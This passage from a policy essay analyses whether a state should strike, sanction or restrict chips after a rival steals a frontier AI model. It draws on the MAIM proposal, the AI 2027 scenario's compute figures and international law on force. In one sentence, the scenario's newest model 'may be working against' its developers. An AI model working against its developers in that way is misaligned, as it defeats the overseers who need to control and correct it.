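In MAIM, a state sabotages a rival that is about to pull too far ahead, so the proposal gives the victim of a theft little reason to strike a thief that has only caught up. Bombing the thief's data centers would reopen the gap in the victim's favor. Other states could reasonably see this as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage of their own.

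The victim has a stronger case for a strike if the thief could end up ahead, for example by having more chips and running more copies of the model than its developer can. It also has a case if the thief uses the model to build a successor with poor safeguards, since a loss of control would threaten every state, whoever was leading. In both situations, the strike would be a response to how the thief was using its compute rather than to the theft itself.

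Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors, whose behavior they consider too unpredictable for deterrence. They would instead keep chips and dangerous weights away from such states. If one of them stole a frontier model, the security they recommend would have failed, and MAIM's threats were never meant to make up for that failure.

After the theft, the thief can still threaten the large data centers that the victim needs to train its next model, which are as exposed as they were before. But a state that depends on stealing its rival's models has a reason to let the next training run finish so that it can copy the result. It would probably attack only if it expected to lose access, or if it feared that the victim was about to move out of reach.

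The victim's most natural response, better security, would bring that moment closer. It would make the next model harder to steal, but it might also shut out the spies and hackers needed for milder forms of sabotage. The thief could still use missiles. The commenter said MAIM would weaken if projects became harder to watch or steal from. To preserve the standoff, the victim would have to leave its rival some way in, which a government seems unlikely to accept soon after a theft.

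If both sides' threats did hold, neither would dare to train a successor, and the stolen model would remain the best that either side had. Without the theft, the thief would have had only its own weaker model. A state that expected a freeze on AI development would therefore have a strong reason to steal the best available model just before the freeze began.

### Resilience as an alternative

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the same month the proposal appeared. Wildeford and Delaney credited the commentary with some of the points in their comparison with MAD. Mueller and Mazarr have since developed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient,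 without disrupting American progress. They think the race is dangerous because states expect the first to build artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war.

These ideas are in tension with MAIM, which depends on data centers staying vulnerable. A government confident that it could withstand whatever a rival did with an advanced model would have less reason to strike after one was stolen. A strike would also achieve less if the thief had made its own data centers equally resilient.

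## Retaliation after a theft, worked through the AI 2027 scenario

No government has publicly had to decide how to answer the theft of a frontier model. The most detailed account of such a decision is a fictional forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows a race to superintelligence month by month. In it, China steals an American model in February 2027 and the United States retaliates. The scenario's five writers, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, aimed for accuracy and drew on trends in computing, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the result one of many possible futures and describe everything after 2026, which includes the theft, as much less certain, so the story is weak evidence of what governments would do. But it gives dates and numbers of chips, from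 which one can work out what a strike would achieve at each point.

### The theft and the American reply

The leading American developer in the scenario is OpenBrain, a fictional company, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government merges the country's AI research around DeepCent and starts building a huge data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So China's leaders wonder whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

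In the scenario, Chinese agents wait to steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithms research and hacks almost as well as the best humans. They copy it in under two hours. An AI monitor at OpenBrain detects an unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House.

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent takes about a month to get its chips running almost as efficiently as the Americans', and it uses Agent-2 for much of that work.

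In the story, nobody proposes bombing until August, six months after the theft, when the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort if America's lead is threatened. In October, some of OpenBrain's researchers and executives argue against pausing their newest model, which may be working against them. They say a pause would give up the lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiate a treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. In both months, the strikes are meant to keep China from catching up, and the theft is only part of the background.

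By August DeepCent is using the stolen model and has trained it further, but its research runs at only half OpenBrain's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this mainly to compute. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, against 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies together. OpenBrain has also closed many of its data centers' fast outside connections, so China will have to train its own models from then on. The theft briefly brought China close to the frontier, but it had too few chips to stay there.

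China's share of compute in the story is close to Epoch AI's real-world estimate, but the six-month lag is longer than the Asia Society's estimate for 2026. The theft is therefore probably worth more to China in the story than it would be in reality.

### Hours after the theft

In the scenario, the victim learns of the theft almost at once. Dean (2025) is less confident in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. Ten people at a security workshop estimated a 47 percent chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month. Dean raised this estimate somewhat and assumed that the government would find out within four weeks. Proving who did it can take longer. The United States disclosed the SolarWinds hack of its agencies in December 2020 but did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021.

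Suppose the White House does know on the first morning. A strike could deny China the model only if it destroyed every readable copy before anyone made another, and the president would have neither a list of copies nor a plan of attack, since the Pentagon begins drawing one up six months later. The obvious target would be the Tianwan site. The numbers in *AI 2027* show roughly what destroying it would remove:

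| | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI compute, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | 5 million | 8.3 million |
| Share at the Tianwan site | 40% | 60% |
| Left if a strike destroys the whole site | 3 million | 3.3 million |
| Time to replace the loss if chips keep arriving at the same rate | under 4 months | 9 months |

Agent-2 takes up about three terabytes, so 48 H100s could hold one instance with some room to spare. If the three million remaining chips were all H100s, they could hold about 62,000 instances. Many of them are scattered among small sites or busy with other work, but a government could find enough for a few hundred instances in days. In February, then, the strike would deny China a few months of large-scale use and delay tuning of the model. The deaths, the ruined buildings and the cost of rebuilding would be punishment, because China would still have the model.

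### Weeks later

A month after the theft, DeepCent has tuned the model and had time to put copies anywhere it likes. A strike could still interrupt the use of thousands of copies as researchers and the training of a successor, because both need many chips. Hacking with a smaller number of copies, and any other work that fits on a few servers, would continue unless China's leaders chose to give it up in response to the strike.

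Waiting lets the victim confirm who stole the model, see how the thief is using it and try milder measures first. But the longer the victim waits, the more a strike looks like punishment for a past act, which matters legally.

### After the thief has trained a successor

Agent-2, the model China stole, triples the speed of OpenBrain's research in January. By August, DeepCent's AIs speed up research tenfold, so they are already well beyond Agent-2. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent has a named model of its own, DeepCent-1, by January 2028. China can then copy and hide the weights of both models, so destroying every remaining copy of Agent-2 would hardly matter to it.

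A strike on compute would do more damage in August than in February. The Tianwan site now holds 60 percent of China's compute, and DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere for less important work. If a strike destroyed the site, DeepCent would be left with a fifth of its chips. By Gan's rule that research speed varies with the square root of compute, it would work at about 45 percent of its former speed. If the government then gave DeepCent all the compute left in the country, that would rise to about 73 percent. Lost time would also matter more than in February, because by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

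Such a strike would deny China a fleet of AI researchers and delay its next model. The target and the reason to strike it would be the same if China had built its successor model without stealing anything. Only the wish to punish is specific to the theft. By then, the strike is a form of the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, aimed at a project under way.

By then, the United States could also slow DeepCent with cyberattacks. Dean estimates that these slow Chinese research by 3 percent in April, 10 percent in August and 40 percent in December 2027, as American AIs become better hackers. The December figure falls between the 27 and 55 percent slowdowns that follow from destroying the Tianwan site. Dean's figures are guesses, though he checked them against a small poll, and they assume a wide American lead in AI hacking. But if they are roughly right, bombing the site would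 gain little over hacking and would add a risk of war.

### Punishing a thief who keeps the model

If a strike cannot take the model away, its supporters have to defend it as punishment. Their best argument is that it could deter the next theft. In AI 2027, China's leaders discuss a second attempt in August, perhaps by getting agents physically into a data center. They might decide against it if they had lost billions of dollars' worth of chips after the first theft. To punish a theft, the retaliating country only has to do more damage than the next model is worth, and it can choose targets that are easy to find instead of having to find every copy or destroy every chip.

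A penalty deters only those who expect it. When China's leaders in the story weigh the theft, they worry about being caught and losing their access, but they don't consider any announced threat of force. Even a thief who expects a penalty will discount it by the chance that it never comes. If the workshop's 47 percent chance of discovery within a month is right and, as a pure guess, the victim would carry out its threat one time in five, the thief faces about a 9 percent chance of being struck. The expected damage then exceeds the gain only if the strike would do the thief more than ten times as much damage as the model is worth. A government can raise that 9 percent by detecting thefts faster or making its threats more believable. Threatening a bigger strike raises the possible damage but makes the threat harder to believe, since the victim would risk more by carrying it out.

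There is little evidence on whether such a lesson lasts. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub, saying it wanted to deter further terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. Libya may still have planned fewer attacks than it otherwise would have, but nobody can count the attacks it abandoned.

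The thief also keeps the model, and if it is valuable enough, the thief's leaders may decide that the theft was worth the loss of data centers. A demand to delete the copies would not change this, because the victim could never confirm that the thief had complied. The victim could use punishment to back up a narrower demand, such as closing a particular site to AI research, but that is compellence, and the victim must be ready to continue the punishment until the thief gives in.

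Other governments would judge whether the strike was proportionate to the theft. States constantly spy on one another, and they usually respond with arrests, expulsions and sanctions. When China was widely blamed for taking the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said in 2015 that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. Britain and the United States jailed or executed the spies they caught but did not bomb the Soviet weapons plants. A missile attack that killed hundreds of engineers over a copied file would probably cost the victim of the theft its allies' support, unless those allies already feared what the thief would do with the model.

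The thief's ability to strike back is a greater obstacle. China has several hundred nuclear warheads and many long-range missiles. It could hit American data centers, or American bases in Asia, and say it was only answering in kind. The exchange might at first look favorable to Washington, because China's compute is largely at one site and American data centers are, as Dean notes, far more spread out. But the American economy depends more on its data centers, and neither government could be sure the other would stop there. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines a China that expects to reach superintelligence three months after the United States and considers striking American data centers to avoid losing. Such a government might welcome an American attack as an excuse to do so.

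Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centers in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations described the strikes on Yandex as retaliation. Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for years, whereas an American strike on Tianwan could start a war between two nuclear powers. It would also land beside a nuclear power station, which in the scenario is the largest in the world.

Better security may do more than a penalty to prevent a second theft. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain restricts its outside connections so much that copying the next model, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to slow research only a little, but they aren't certain it would stop China's largest possible effort. Deterrence by punishment matters most until full protection against such an effort is in place, which Dean estimates would take about twelve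 months. Most of the 27 people polled at an earlier security workshop doubted that even a crash program costing over $100 billion could achieve that protection in six.

### Cutting large-scale use as partial denial

Supporters of a middle position between denial and punishment accept that the thief will keep the model, but argue that taking away most of the thief's chips is still justified. They worry more about a hundred thousand copies doing research or attacking networks at once than about the model advising officials or doing a little hacking. A strike can stop such large-scale use for a while, and a nine-month interruption could decide a race in which the leader is only two months ahead.

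This accurately describes what a strike does, and it is a better reason for one than anger about the theft. But it justifies a strike only if the thief is close to using the model at a dangerous scale and the victim has a plan for the time it gains. If the thief is not close, the strike destroys chips that it would have replaced by the time they mattered. The first condition fails in February 2027, because China would replace the lost chips in under four months and OpenBrain would still be ahead. As for the second, if the victim spends the nine months widening its lead, the thief has a strong reason to rebuild in secret and retaliate. If the victim wants a treaty, it could try offering one first, but in the story the United States turns down China's approaches just as the Pentagon begins planning strikes.

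Acting on the middle position would also kill many people and create a serious risk of war, and the victim would have to accept both again each time the thief rebuilt. These harms seem justified only if large-scale use of the stolen model threatened something comparable, such as the collapse of nuclear deterrence or an AI that nobody could control. Even then, the victim should first have tried cyberattacks and cutting off the thief's supply of chips. If the theft mainly gives a rival better software, the middle position fails.

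### Sanctions and tighter chip controls

Like a strike, chip controls limit the compute that a thief needs for large-scale use, but they work slowly because they reduce future supply and leave existing machines alone. In the scenario, China could run Agent-2 on the chips it already owned even if the United States stopped every shipment on the day of the theft. The United States tightens its controls only in August, six months after the theft, and Kokotajlo and colleagues then expect China to fall further behind.

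Over a year or more, export controls could matter as much as bombs. In the strike model, attacks on chip production delayed a defender nearly ten times as long at their peak as attacks on data centers did. Export controls can cause part of that delay without killing anyone, and how much depends on where the thief gets its chips. AI 2027 assumes that China added the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in the year to mid-2026, of which 450,000 were smuggled, 250,000 were legal imports and 800,000 came from Huawei. Controls that stopped every import would have cut that growth by 47 percent. Huawei's production would have continued unless the controls also covered the foreign memory chips and factory equipment it needs. Later in the scenario, the United States fits chips with devices that report their location, which would make smuggling harder.

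Financial sanctions punish particular companies and officials without directly taking away compute, and a government can adjust or withdraw them. After the SolarWinds hack, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, and Russia responded in kind without using military force. But sanctions can leave a thief no worse off if it has already lost access to American banks and chips, and the threat of more may do little to deter a state already under heavy sanctions.

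| | Strike on data centers | Chip controls | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the stolen files | None, unless every copy is hit | None | None |
| Effect on large-scale use | Sudden, and fades as chips arrive | Gradual, and grows for as long as controls hold | Small, through cost |
| Can the victim reverse it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main risk | War with a nuclear power | Smuggling and faster domestic production | The thief accepts the cost |

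### What governments have proposed

American proposals in 2026 have mostly dealt with distillation, which does not copy weights. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his claim that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported his promise that the administration would help companies build defenses and would look for ways to punish offenders.

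A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Despite its name, the bill covers attacks that extract a model's abilities. It would require the government to assess these attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The accusations behind the bill concerned fake accounts. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 of them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

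In July the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called such copying theft of intellectual property. Trade and finance officials would be the natural ones to respond to a commercial theft. A government that saw stolen weights as a military danger would presumably have its defense officials speak.

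No government appears to have said publicly that it would answer the theft of weights with force. Some researchers have urged the American government to plan for such a theft. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, work through a case in which a foreign state steals the weights of a model whose developer planned to pause work on it for safety reasons. They conclude that the government would have few options afterward, because nobody can "unrelease" weights, and that a response might require an agreement among everyone who held a copy. They would put most of the effort into prevention, including diplomacy with a suspected thief and disrupting its hackers before they act. They also recommend setting red lines in advance and holding emergency drills. The drills would at least show officials that a strike could recover little.

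### Force, reprisals and espionage in law

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, which plainly covers firing missiles at data centers on another state's territory. The Charter allows two main exceptions: action authorized by the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes, and self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Without the Council's authorization, a victim that wanted to bomb the thief's data centers would have to argue that the theft was an armed attack, or that one was coming.

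In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbors, and it argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had supplied. The court held that giving rebels weapons or supplies was not an armed attack, though it could be unlawful. Copying files falls well below that threshold because it kills nobody, destroys nothing, and leaves the owner with the original.

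The United States accepts a lower bar for self-defense. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that any unlawful use of force could justify it. Even on that view, the theft would have to be a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, excludes cyber theft and intelligence gathering from the category of armed attack.

The status of espionage under international law is uncertain. Nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own law and employs spies abroad, and no treaty bans peacetime spying in general. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) concludes that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, though the method used may. France has said that breaking into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that a separate rule against such violations exists.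 In 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. That promise was political, not legally binding, and a state that stole the model for its army could argue that it did not apply.

The uncertainty matters because a state may answer a breach of international law with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending a treaty obligation. Under limits set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, countermeasures must be proportionate, must be intended to make the other state comply, and may not involve force. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration also says that states must refrain from armed reprisals, which are forcible responses to an earlier wrong. If the theft broke no rule, the victim cannot use countermeasures, but it can still take unfriendly steps that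 are lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. Most sanctions and chip controls are easiest to defend as lawful steps of this kind.

The ban also covers threats. In 1996 the court advised that where using force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. Deterrence by punishment requires a government to threaten to bomb anyone who steals its weights, and that threat could break the Charter before any theft occurs.

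Even if a court treated the theft as an armed attack, self-defense would still have to be necessary and proportionate to the aim of stopping or repelling that attack. A strike that left the model in the thief's hands would do neither. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that the American measures were not necessary, partly because they came months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. In 2003 it rejected the American claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 had been self-defense, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them had not been necessary. A victim that chose data centers because they were expensive would also have difficulty showing necessity.

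Partial denial is easier to justify, because reducing the thief's ability to run the model is at least related to preventing harm. But the harm would have to be imminent. Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, and some define "imminent" very broadly, while others reject any right to act before an attack occurs. A rival's use of a stolen model for research, or its possible future use for hacking, is not an imminent attack under the usual definition. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, although Israel said it was preventing a nuclear bomb.

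A strike at Tianwan would also raise a problem under the laws of war. With narrow exceptions, the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on military targets near a nuclear power station if the attacks could release radiation and severely harm civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but China and many American allies have, and those allies would have to consider it before lending bases or intelligence.

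The legal position would change if the thief used the model to attack the country it was stolen from. Suppose thousands of copies shut down hospitals and power grids, and people died. Many governments would call that an armed attack, and the victim could lawfully strike the data centers running the model if nothing milder would stop the attack in time. The same would be true if the attacker had built or downloaded the model instead of stealing it.
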